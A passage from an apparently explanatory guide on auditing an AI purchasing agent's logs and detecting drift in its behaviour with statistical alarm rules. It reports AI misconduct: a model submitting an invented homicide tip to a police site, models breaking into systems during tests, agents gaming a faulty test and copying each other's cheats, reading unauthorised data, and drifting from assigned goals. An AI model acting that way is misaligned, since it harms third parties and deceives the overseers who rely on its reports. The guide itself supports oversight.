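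The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. The first assumption is doubtful because the harness invented content in experiments by Dai and colleagues. An auditor should therefore confirm an apparent violation in the mail server's records before accusing anyone. The second assumption may also be disputed, because Zhao treats a mail server run by another team in the same company as independent, and a supplier in a dispute may not. For contract 117, the copy of the notice on the supplier's own mail server is better evidence.

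Even a good second record can leave gaps. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the agent's log is signed and valid but lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. A person could have sent the fourth, because other people used the same account. The purchasing agent should therefore have its own mailbox and bank login. The company should also list every channel for sending notices, since the mail server won't record a notice that the agent submits through a supplier's website.

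A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window is weak evidence of approval, because the agent's own software records it. Zhao requires an approval that comes from a separate system and covers the exact recipient and attachment. One approval may cover a batch of documents, so staff don't have to confirm each message. No log can show whether the head of purchasing read the notice carefully.

### Cost, privacy and deletion

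Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ show two ways to build a log that others can verify. Agent Flight Recorder is mainly for disputes between organisations, while aiAuthZ is a gate that also records its decisions.

| | Agent Flight Recorder | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log | At most 30 microseconds for the check and the entry together |
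| Storage per entry | 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log | No figure |
| Outside anchor | Blockchain, at about $2.30 per 100,000 entries | Left to the operator |
| Access for an auditor | A separate key for each entry | One master key, held by the gateway |
| Deletion of personal data | Destroy the keys | Erase the encrypted content and keep the row |

The times come from different tests, so they don't show which system is faster. Both are negligible compared with a call to a language model, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. The purchasing agent's 10,000 entries a year would take up about 5 megabytes with Agent Flight Recorder, not counting the documents.

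The price of anchoring depends on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 real transactions on a test network and assumed typical fees. They estimated that anchoring once every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring once per working day would cost the purchasing company about 60 cents a year on the cheaper network and about $1,700 on Ethereum.

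Privacy is a harder problem because the log contains the names of approvers and suppliers' employees, and data protection law may require the company to delete some of them. Deleting a whole entry would break the hash chain. Both systems avoid this by calculating the chain from a hash of each entry's content and storing the content itself separately, encrypted. After the content is deleted, an auditor can still verify that the entry existed and that nobody changed the rest of the chain.

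The two systems differ in how thoroughly they delete content. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted content from its database, marks the row as redacted, and logs the redaction. But it encrypts everything with one master key, so anyone with that key and an old backup can still read the deleted content. The company must also delete the content from its backups.

Destroying an entry's encryption key makes every copy of the entry unreadable, including those in backups. In Agent Flight Recorder, however, the software derives each entry's key from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. If the operator deletes only the entry's key, the entry is still recoverable because the software can derive the key again. The operator has to re-encrypt any other entries in the batch that it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key and any means of recreating it. A company that expects many deletion requests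 would do better to generate a separate random key for each entry.

If the deleted text was only a person's name, someone can still recover it from the remaining hash by hashing likely names until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the text. Unencrypted fields should contain a staff number instead of a name.

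Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law also allows a company to keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, so the company can usually keep the approval for contract 117 while a dispute is possible.

aiAuthZ has a further weakness as evidence. It confirms a user's message with a secret key that the gateway also holds, so the gateway could have produced the confirmation itself. The result may convince the company, but it needn't convince the supplier. For notices and large orders, the head of purchasing should sign with a private key that no other system has.

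### Which record-keeping laws apply

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to Zhang, Article 19 sets the same minimum for the system's provider.

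These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and older publications still give that date, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Most purchasing agents probably won't count as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the stand-alone high-risk category covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that orders parts from companies isn't used for any of these. One that also manages freelancers might count, because the employment category includes decisions to end work-related contracts. A company should check this before it extends the agent to new kinds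 of contract.

A log that satisfies Article 12 may still be poor evidence. The article doesn't require hash chains or anchors, and it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A six-month retention period may also be too short. In July 2027, the company could delete the entry for the January notice, but the supplier might sue years later. But tax and commercial law often requires companies to keep invoices and business letters for several years, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

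Some industries have stricter rules. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep many of their records for three or six years. An electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing the records, or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original of a changed or deleted record. A hash chain alone wouldn't satisfy the audit-trail option, because it reveals a change but can't restore the original text. The rule could cover the records of an agent that trades for a broker-dealer, but it doesn't cover those of a manufacturer's purchasing agent.

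### Someone has to read the log

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on randomly chosen websites, including a Philadelphia police site that asks for information about unsolved murders. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model invented an eyewitness account of a real killing and submitted it. Anthropic's logs contained the action from the start, but the company didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October. The police criticised the delay.

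Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but doesn't name the organisations affected. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. A similar delay could be expensive for the purchasing company. If the agent sent the notice for contract 117 by mistake on 22 January and nobody found out until 72 days later, on 4 April, the contract would have expired four days before the discovery.

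The company can't rely on the recipient to notice either. In Philadelphia, the email that should have alerted the police to the tip went to a spam folder. A supplier may also accept an unexpected notice without asking about it.

A search of the log after an incident can also miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the set in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that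 the software flagged. This search found no further cases of similar severity.

The purchasing agent's log is tiny by comparison, so software can check all of it every day. The software should compare each notice with the mail server's records and each payment with the bank's, in both directions, and verify the chain against the last anchor. A named employee should receive every mismatch the same day, along with a short list of notices sent and contracts ended. The software should also log the result of each check, because otherwise nobody can tell a day without mismatches from a day when the check didn't run.

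## Choose what to measure and record a baseline

A daily check of the log can reveal a payment missing from the bank's records, but not a gradual change in how often the agent asks for a better price. To detect that change, the operator has to decide which behaviour to count and record how the agent behaved when the company accepted the agent.

### Six causes of drift

| Cause | In the supplier example | Fault or proper adaptation |
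|---|---|---|
| Long context within one run | Late in a long session, the agent stops asking for discounts | Fault |
| Accumulated memory | A saved note about one supplier influences orders from another | Fault, unless the note is current and relevant |
| Changed model or prompt | After an update, the agent accepts more first offers | Adaptation only if the company wanted this |
| Changed tools | The index service starts returning 3 instead of 0.03 for 3% | Fault, though it lies in the tool |
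| Changed mix of contracts | More difficult renewals come up in December | Neither, if the agent treats each type as before |
| Habits from other agents | The agent copies a trick for getting around the price cap | Fault |

A change in an agent's behaviour is proper adaptation if it follows from new terms, new instructions or a new market. Sometimes the agent is at fault for not changing, as when it still accepts 10.30 euros under contract 117 after the parties have lowered the cap below that amount. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes such failures, in which an agent acts on an old version of a fact although the current one is in its context, the text the model reads before each step. Better search doesn't help because the agent already has the current version.

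### Long runs and inherited histories

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its prompt, such as low emissions, then used news and emails to press it towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal fell below the share in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

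When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated it, average scores over 20 random seeds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful prompt reduced them significantly. In a harder test, the agents first had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 90,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters.

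The agents were worse at selling stocks that no longer fitted the goal than at buying suitable new ones. A purchasing agent could have the same weakness, so the operator should also count the agent's omissions, such as failing to request a better price before a renewal.

When the researchers replaced the earlier steps with filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so length alone didn't explain the drift. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

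Those four models are now old, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the fund simulation with newer ones and ten seeds. Over 30 steps under pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted. But the others did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and in the longest goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did.

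Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting. Both simulations also offered only two clear-cut goals, unlike most purchasing decisions. Still, a company that replaces its agent's model has good reason to start the new one without the old transcripts.

Software that shortens a long context may also silently omit the operator's rules, according to *Governance Decay* (2026). *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that every model tested on running a simulated vending-machine business had some runs that went badly wrong, with no clear connection to how full the context was. Limiting session length therefore does not replace measuring what the agent does.

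### Accumulated memory or a changed workload

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse these two causes. The researchers gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox. Violations, such as leaks of private information, mounted over time. Violations also mounted for an agent without memory, because the incoming emails were becoming more sensitive.

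To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers copied the agent's memory at several stages and tested it with each copy on the same questions, without saving anything from the tests. They also asked each question with no memory. Agents with memory committed more violations, and the rate tended to rise as the memory grew. An operator can use the same method. If the purchasing agent used to do equally well on fixed tests with and without its memory, but now does worse with it, the memory is the likely cause.

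Even harmless notes in an agent's memory can affect its tool calls. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences unrelated to the task. For example, a note that a user skims novels might lead an agent to choose a "quick" check of a large product catalogue instead of a comprehensive one. Across eight models, such notes made 38% to 83% of the important settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. These rates are a worst case because the researchers selected their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect. The same effect could lead an agent to pay for express delivery because of a note that the head of purchasing hates waiting.

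### Changes the company did not make

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a fixed version that customers could select. DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for several successive versions of the model. Changes to a provider's safety filters, hidden instructions or request routing can also alter behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

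Changes in model behaviour can be large. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the tests embedded in a program, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that models with the same name and interface behaved very differently in mid-August and early October.

Some shifts in behaviour last only days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested chatbots with the same questions every day for a month. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff date, and its answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. A monthly test could easily miss such changes, so a small daily test is worth having.

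### Habits picked up from other agents

Companies often let several agents share a record of their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads through such records, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test, and the agent could report the faulty test instead.

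When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the increase came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Given that sentence but no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen a cheat, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for notes from agents that had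 seen none.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where the record did not show whether the work was accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of these experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't predict how often purchasing agents would copy each other. But the experiments do suggest that if one agent records a price increase above the cap as a "delivery fee" and the gate accepts it, other agents that read the record may do the same. The operator should therefore measure each agent separately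 and check where a new habit first appeared.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for all of an agent's behaviour. The Agent Stability Index has 12 parts in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of answers; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 25% | Choice of tools; order of calls; values in the calls |
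| Coordination between agents | 25% | Agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 20% | Length of output; new types of error; human interventions |

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath averages the three parts in each group and then applies the weights to get the index. He calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and diagnoses drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

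Rath reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable (an index below 0.85) after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success was 50.6% in drifting systems and 87.3% in stable ones. Because these results come from simulations and not deployed systems, they don't show that the purchasing agent will drift after 73 actions, which is less than two days' work.

The list of parts is useful, but the combined score can hide a serious problem. Human interventions account for a third of the last group, or 6.7% of the index. If that part fell from 1 to 0 and every other part stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.93. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that harmful training clearly changed some kinds of behaviour in real models, while an overall score across seven kinds didn't move. An operator should therefore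 keep the measures separate.

### Six measures compared

| Measure | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff corrections | Days, or months for a wrong notice date | Low, since staff make them anyway | Errors nobody notices |
| Gate rejections | None | Almost none | Poor decisions that the rules allow |
| Distance from authority limits | Same day | Low | Bad bargains far below the limits |
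| Distribution of prices and dates | Weeks, until there are enough actions | Low | Correct-looking values on the wrong contracts |
| Order of tool calls | Same day | Moderate, since it needs a complete log | Wrong values in the right order |
| Scores on fixed test contracts | Hours after a test | Highest, for writing and running the tests | Situations the tests don't include |

Events outside the agent can affect most of these measures. Corrections rise if staff start checking more carefully, and rejections rise if the company tightens a rule. The fixed tests are the exception, because their contracts, supplier messages and index figures stay the same.

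**Distance from limits.** The operator can record each supplier's monthly total as a share of the 50,000-euro limit. If the number of totals above 47,500 euros rises from two a month to ten, someone should look at the orders, even though all of them are permitted. Agents can also exceed limits on data access. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed a boundary in 57% of runs, usually by reading data it didn't need. The tests were designed to provoke this, and the "drift" in the title happens within a single run, but the operator should still track which records the agent reads.

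**Order of tool calls.** Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compares two runs with this formula:

`similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence)`

Suppose the agent used to read the contract, look up the index, check past increases and then set the price. If it now only reads the contract and sets the price, two of the four calls are missing, so the similarity is 0.5. The similarity would still be 1 if the agent made all four calls but set the price to 13.00 instead of 10.30.

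Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, without changing anything between runs. The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs, while a comparable measure for the values in the calls averaged 0.69. Models that called tools in a more consistent order on a task succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for less consistent models. Consistency in the values did not predict success, because many differences were harmless variations in wording. In contract work, the operator should ignore differences in the wording of search queries but compare every price, date and recipient exactly.

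### Compare two distributions

Rath's index uses several measures of how far a distribution has moved, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares in each category.

If the 1,200 contracts each run for a year, about 100 come up for renewal every month. Suppose the outcomes for two months are:

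| New price | Baseline month | Recent month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Higher | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The distance is (12 + 2 + 10) / 2 = 12 points, so 12% of the renewals would have to change category to make the two months identical.

That is weak evidence of drift, because two samples of 100 renewals would differ by about 8 points on average even if nothing had changed, and by 12 or more about one time in six. The measure also counts a 1% price increase the same as a 30% one, and it can't show whether the agent or the market caused the shift.

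Measuring what the agent does can be more informative than measuring the price it obtains. If the agent asks for a better price at 60 of 100 renewals and later at only 40 of 100, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 200. The operator should therefore record how often the agent asks, as well as the resulting price.

### Build a set of test contracts

Each test contract is a copy of an old contract with invented names, a simulated supplier and a known correct result. One could be based on contract 117, with a 4% rise in the index and a supplier who demands 10.50 euros. The agent passes if it records 10.30 euros and refuses the rest of the increase. Other tests should cover notices, renewals and invoices, including some cases that the agent should refer to an employee. The tests need their own database and mailbox so that no test notice reaches a real supplier.

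*RADE* (2026) describes a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system on such a set: the share of cases in which the type of outcome changes, for example from "refer to an employee" to "act". If the type changes for three of 60 contracts, the result is 5%. The new outcomes may be better, but staff know which three cases to inspect. The statistic misses a change from 10.30 to 10.50, because the agent acts both times, so the operator also has to score whether each result is correct.

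An agent's test scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured variation in single answers from two small models. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers to a repeated prompt was about 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other.

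The operator should therefore run the whole set several times before relying on it. Suppose the agent passes 53, 55, 54, 56 and 52 of 60 test contracts in five rounds. The average is 54, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a standard statistical test would detect 80% of the time. For two sets of rounds, this gives:

`smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / rounds in each set)`

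Comparing one round with another can detect a change as small as about six contracts. Comparing five rounds before with five after can detect a change of about three, and detecting half that would take 20 rounds in each set. Five rounds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the operator should update it as more results come in.

Running more rounds on the same test contracts doesn't make them more representative. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between repeated runs of a task from differences between tasks. To learn more about how the agent handles other contracts, the operator has to add new contracts to the test set.

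The results for each contract are also worth keeping. In *AgentLens* (2026), an agent attempted 32 test cases in five identical rounds. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. For a contract with mixed results, a single new failure is weak evidence of drift. If the agent passed a contract in all five baseline rounds and now fails it in all five, someone should investigate, even if the total score is the same.

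The tests must use the same settings as the live agent. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their shares of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest differed by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. With reasoning switched off, the shares differed by 30.4 points. A company that tests its agent with reasoning on, then runs it with reasoning off to save money, could miss a change like this.

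### Record the baseline from live work

Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline. For the purchasing agent, that is half a day of actions, and at a 2% error rate there is a 67% chance that none of them would be errors. After three weeks, or 600 actions, the operator would expect 12 errors, which would give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1.1% to 3.5%. After 12 weeks, or 2,400 actions, the interval would narrow to between 1.5% and 2.6%.

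A longer period is more precise only if nothing important changes during it. If the provider replaces the model in week five, the operator has two shorter baselines. The record should therefore include:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and gate rules, copied from the log
- the temperature and reasoning settings
- a read-only copy of the agent's memory
- the number of actions of each type and their results
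- the repeated scores on the test contracts

Staff also have to check the period before they accept it as a baseline. If the agent accepted too many first offers from the beginning, a later comparison will show no drift, even though the company has been overpaying. Comparing a random sample of 200 actions with the signed contracts would give some idea of the errors that normal corrections miss.

Staff need the same amount of time to correct errors in the baseline period and in any period compared with it. By June, they may have found almost all the errors from January but only half of those from May, so the agent will seem to have improved. One solution is to count only corrections made within 30 days of the action, and to wait until 30 days after a month ends before comparing it with the baseline. Errors that take longer to appear, such as a wrong notice date, need a separate count.

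### Split the figures by contract type

Suppose the agent makes four price adjustments a day and 36 other binding actions, each with an error rate of 2%. Then the error rate for price adjustments rises to 20%:

| | Actions a day | Errors a day before | Errors a day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price adjustments | 4 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Other actions | 36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total | 40 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Overall error rate | | 2.0% | 3.8% |

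The overall error rate nearly doubles, while errors in price adjustments rise tenfold, from about one every two and a half weeks to four a week. Someone who looks only at the total may see a modest deterioration and miss that price adjustments have become unreliable.

The overall error rate can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. For example, an agent might make errors in 1% of routine actions and 6% of difficult ones. With 32 routine and eight difficult actions a day, its overall error rate is 2%. If the mix changes to 24 and 16, the rate rises to 3%, although the agent is just as reliable on each type. To correct for this, the operator can apply the new error rate for each type to the old mix, which gives 2% again.

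Very small groups produce too few errors for a useful baseline. At four price adjustments a day and a 2% error rate, the operator would expect only about five errors in 12 weeks. Dividing the price adjustments further by country and product would leave most groups with none, and more groups also mean more false alarms. A split into orders, price adjustments, renewals, notices and payments is probably enough to start with. Notices may be too rare for live figures to be very useful, so they should make up a larger share of the test set than of the agent's live work.

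## Set an alarm rule that separates drift from chance

Suppose the operator has accepted a baseline of staff correcting 2% of the agent's actions, and the true rate then rises to 5%. At 40 actions a day, the average rises from 0.8 corrections a day to 2. A single day's count can't reliably show the difference, so the operator needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. It can compare rules by the average time between false alarms and the average delay between a real change and the alarm.

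### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if nothing had changed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, which allows a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. A daily test on the purchasing agent would raise an alarm at three or more corrections, which happen by chance on 4.6% of days. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 61%.

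Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each day separately, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real difference between two groups. An analyst who tested the growing data 100 times found a "significant" difference in 37.6% of the studies. With 100 tests on fresh data, the figure would have been 99.4%. If the tests continue without limit, the risk of a false finding can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, calls the practice "peeking" and notes that study reports rarely mention it.

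Monitoring consists of nothing but peeking, so it needs rules designed for repeated use.

### A Shewhart chart on daily counts

Walter Shewhart's control chart compares each new value with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. For daily corrections, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.89. The limit is therefore about 3.5, so the chart raises an alarm at four or more corrections in a day.

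At a rate of 2%, the probability of four or more is 0.82% a day, so a false alarm occurs every 121 working days on average. At 5%, the probability is 13.8%, so the alarm takes 7.2 working days on average, with a 23% chance of taking more than ten.

| Alarm at | Working days between false alarms | Average delay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 22 | 3.1 days |
| 4 or more | 121 | 7.2 days |
| 5 or more | 851 | 20.8 days |

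The chart can miss drift because it doesn't take earlier days into account. If staff corrected exactly three actions every day for a week, the chart would never alarm. Yet at a true rate of 2%, the chance of at least three corrections on five days in a row is about one in five million.

### CUSUM adds up weak evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. Hospitals use it to monitor treatment results, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the score changes after each action as follows:

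`new score = max(0, old score + w)`
`w = ln(0.05 / 0.02) = +0.916 if staff corrected the action`
`w = ln(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031 if they did not`

Each w is the logarithm of the outcome's probability at a 5% correction rate divided by its probability at 2%. About 30 uncorrected actions cancel one correction. A day with two corrections among 40 actions adds 0.65 to the score, and a day with none subtracts 1.24, but the score never falls below zero. This floor prevents a long good period from lowering the score so far that it hides a later decline.

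The operator sets the alarm at a CUSUM score of 4. From a score of zero, five corrections trigger it if there are no more than 18 uncorrected actions between the first and the last. If actions are independent, the average time between false alarms is about 5,750 actions, or 144 working days. After the correction rate rises to 5%, the alarm takes an average of about 206 actions, or 5.2 working days, to sound from a score of zero. CUSUM therefore gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects the rise sooner.

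*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites a classical result that no other rule with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The result holds only if the operator knows the rates before and after the drift, and nobody knows the second in advance. If the rate rises only to 3%, CUSUM with the same weights takes about 23 days to raise an alarm, compared with 32 for the Shewhart chart.

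*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* explains that, in surgery, the alarm threshold is a compromise between quick detection and few false alarms. For the purchasing agent, the compromise depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee only has to read 20 recent actions, a false alarm every few months is acceptable. If every alarm stops the agent, the operator may prefer a higher threshold.

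### What these figures assume

Both charts need the right baseline. Twelve weeks of records can't rule out that the true rate was 2.6% all along. If it was, CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 41 working days instead of every 144, and the Shewhart chart about every 50 instead of every 121. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes the same criticism of classical methods in general, because their thresholds often rely on the distribution before the change being known or simple.

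A changed mix of contracts can also set off an alarm. If more difficult renewals raise the overall rate from 2% to 3%, CUSUM will alarm after about 23 days on average, although the agent hasn't changed. Hospitals have the same problem when they admit sicker patients, and the hospital version of CUSUM solves it by adjusting the weights to each patient's risk. If the expected error rate is `p` and the operator wants to detect the odds of an error rising by a factor `R`, the weights are:

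`corrected action: ln(R / (1 − p + R × p))`
`uncorrected action: ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p))`

A rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% corresponds to `R` = 2.58. At that value, a routine action with an expected error rate of 1% lowers the score by 0.016 if it needs no correction and raises it by 0.93 if it does. For a difficult action with an expected error rate of 6%, the score falls by 0.091 or rises by 0.86. A month with many difficult renewals will bring more corrections, but each difficult action that needs none lowers the score more than a routine one does.

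Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. If a supplier changes its invoice format, the agent may misread five invoices in an afternoon for that one reason and set off the CUSUM alarm. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such dependence is normal for language models in use, because earlier outputs, tool results and user feedback influence later outputs. The operator can count errors with one known cause as a single correction, provided it did the same for the baseline.

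### An e-process can be inspected at any time

An e-process measures evidence in a way that stays valid however often someone looks at it. It resembles the winnings of a gambler who bets against the baseline at fair odds. For the purchasing agent, the evidence starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 2.5 (0.05 / 0.02) after each corrected action and by 0.969 (0.95 / 0.98) after each other action. If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is:

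`0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1`

The evidence therefore doesn't grow on average unless the rate has risen. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the correction rate stays at or below 2%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, not 5% per day or per test. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value method raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies after 100 looks.

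The guarantee holds as long as the chance of a correction, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 2%, even if the actions aren't independent. The afternoon of misread invoices would still violate this condition.

The first two rules have an average time between false alarms, so they will eventually raise one. An e-process may never raise one, but it can be very slow to detect drift. If the agent is already at 5% when monitoring starts, the alarm comes after about five days. If the agent first works at 2% for 100 days, the evidence shrinks to almost nothing, and the alarm comes about 79 days after the rate rises to 5%.

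Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation and combining them into what they call an e-detector. One way to combine them is to replace the evidence with 1 whenever it falls below 1 and then continue multiplying. In the supplier example, this is CUSUM without the logarithm. Raising an alarm when the combined evidence reaches 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations between false alarms.

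This guarantee is much weaker than the calculated figure of 5,750 actions, which holds only if actions are independent and the baseline is right. A CUSUM score of 4 corresponds to evidence of about 55, which guarantees 55 actions between false alarms, or less than two days. To guarantee 5,000 actions without assuming independence, the operator has to set the alarm at an evidence level of 5,000, or a CUSUM score of 8.5, which increases the average detection delay from five days to about 12.

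| Rule | False alarms at 2% | Average delay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, alarm at four a day | One every 121 working days | 7.2 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4 | One every 144 working days | 5.2 days |
| Single e-process, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 5 days if the change comes at the start, much longer if it comes late |
| E-detector, alarm at 5,000 | On average, at least 125 working days apart | About 12 days |

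For the purchasing agent, CUSUM at 4 is a sensible start if an alarm only leads to a check by an employee. The e-detector makes more sense if an alarm stops the agent automatically, because the operator then needs a limit on false alarms that holds even if the model of the errors is poor.

### Late and missing corrections

All these delays assume that staff correct a wrong action on the day it happens. In practice, the correction may come weeks later or not at all. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late results on drift detection for a system that predicts mental-health outcomes. The detector alarmed soon after the system got worse when results were immediate, but did not alarm within the simulated period when they were a month late.

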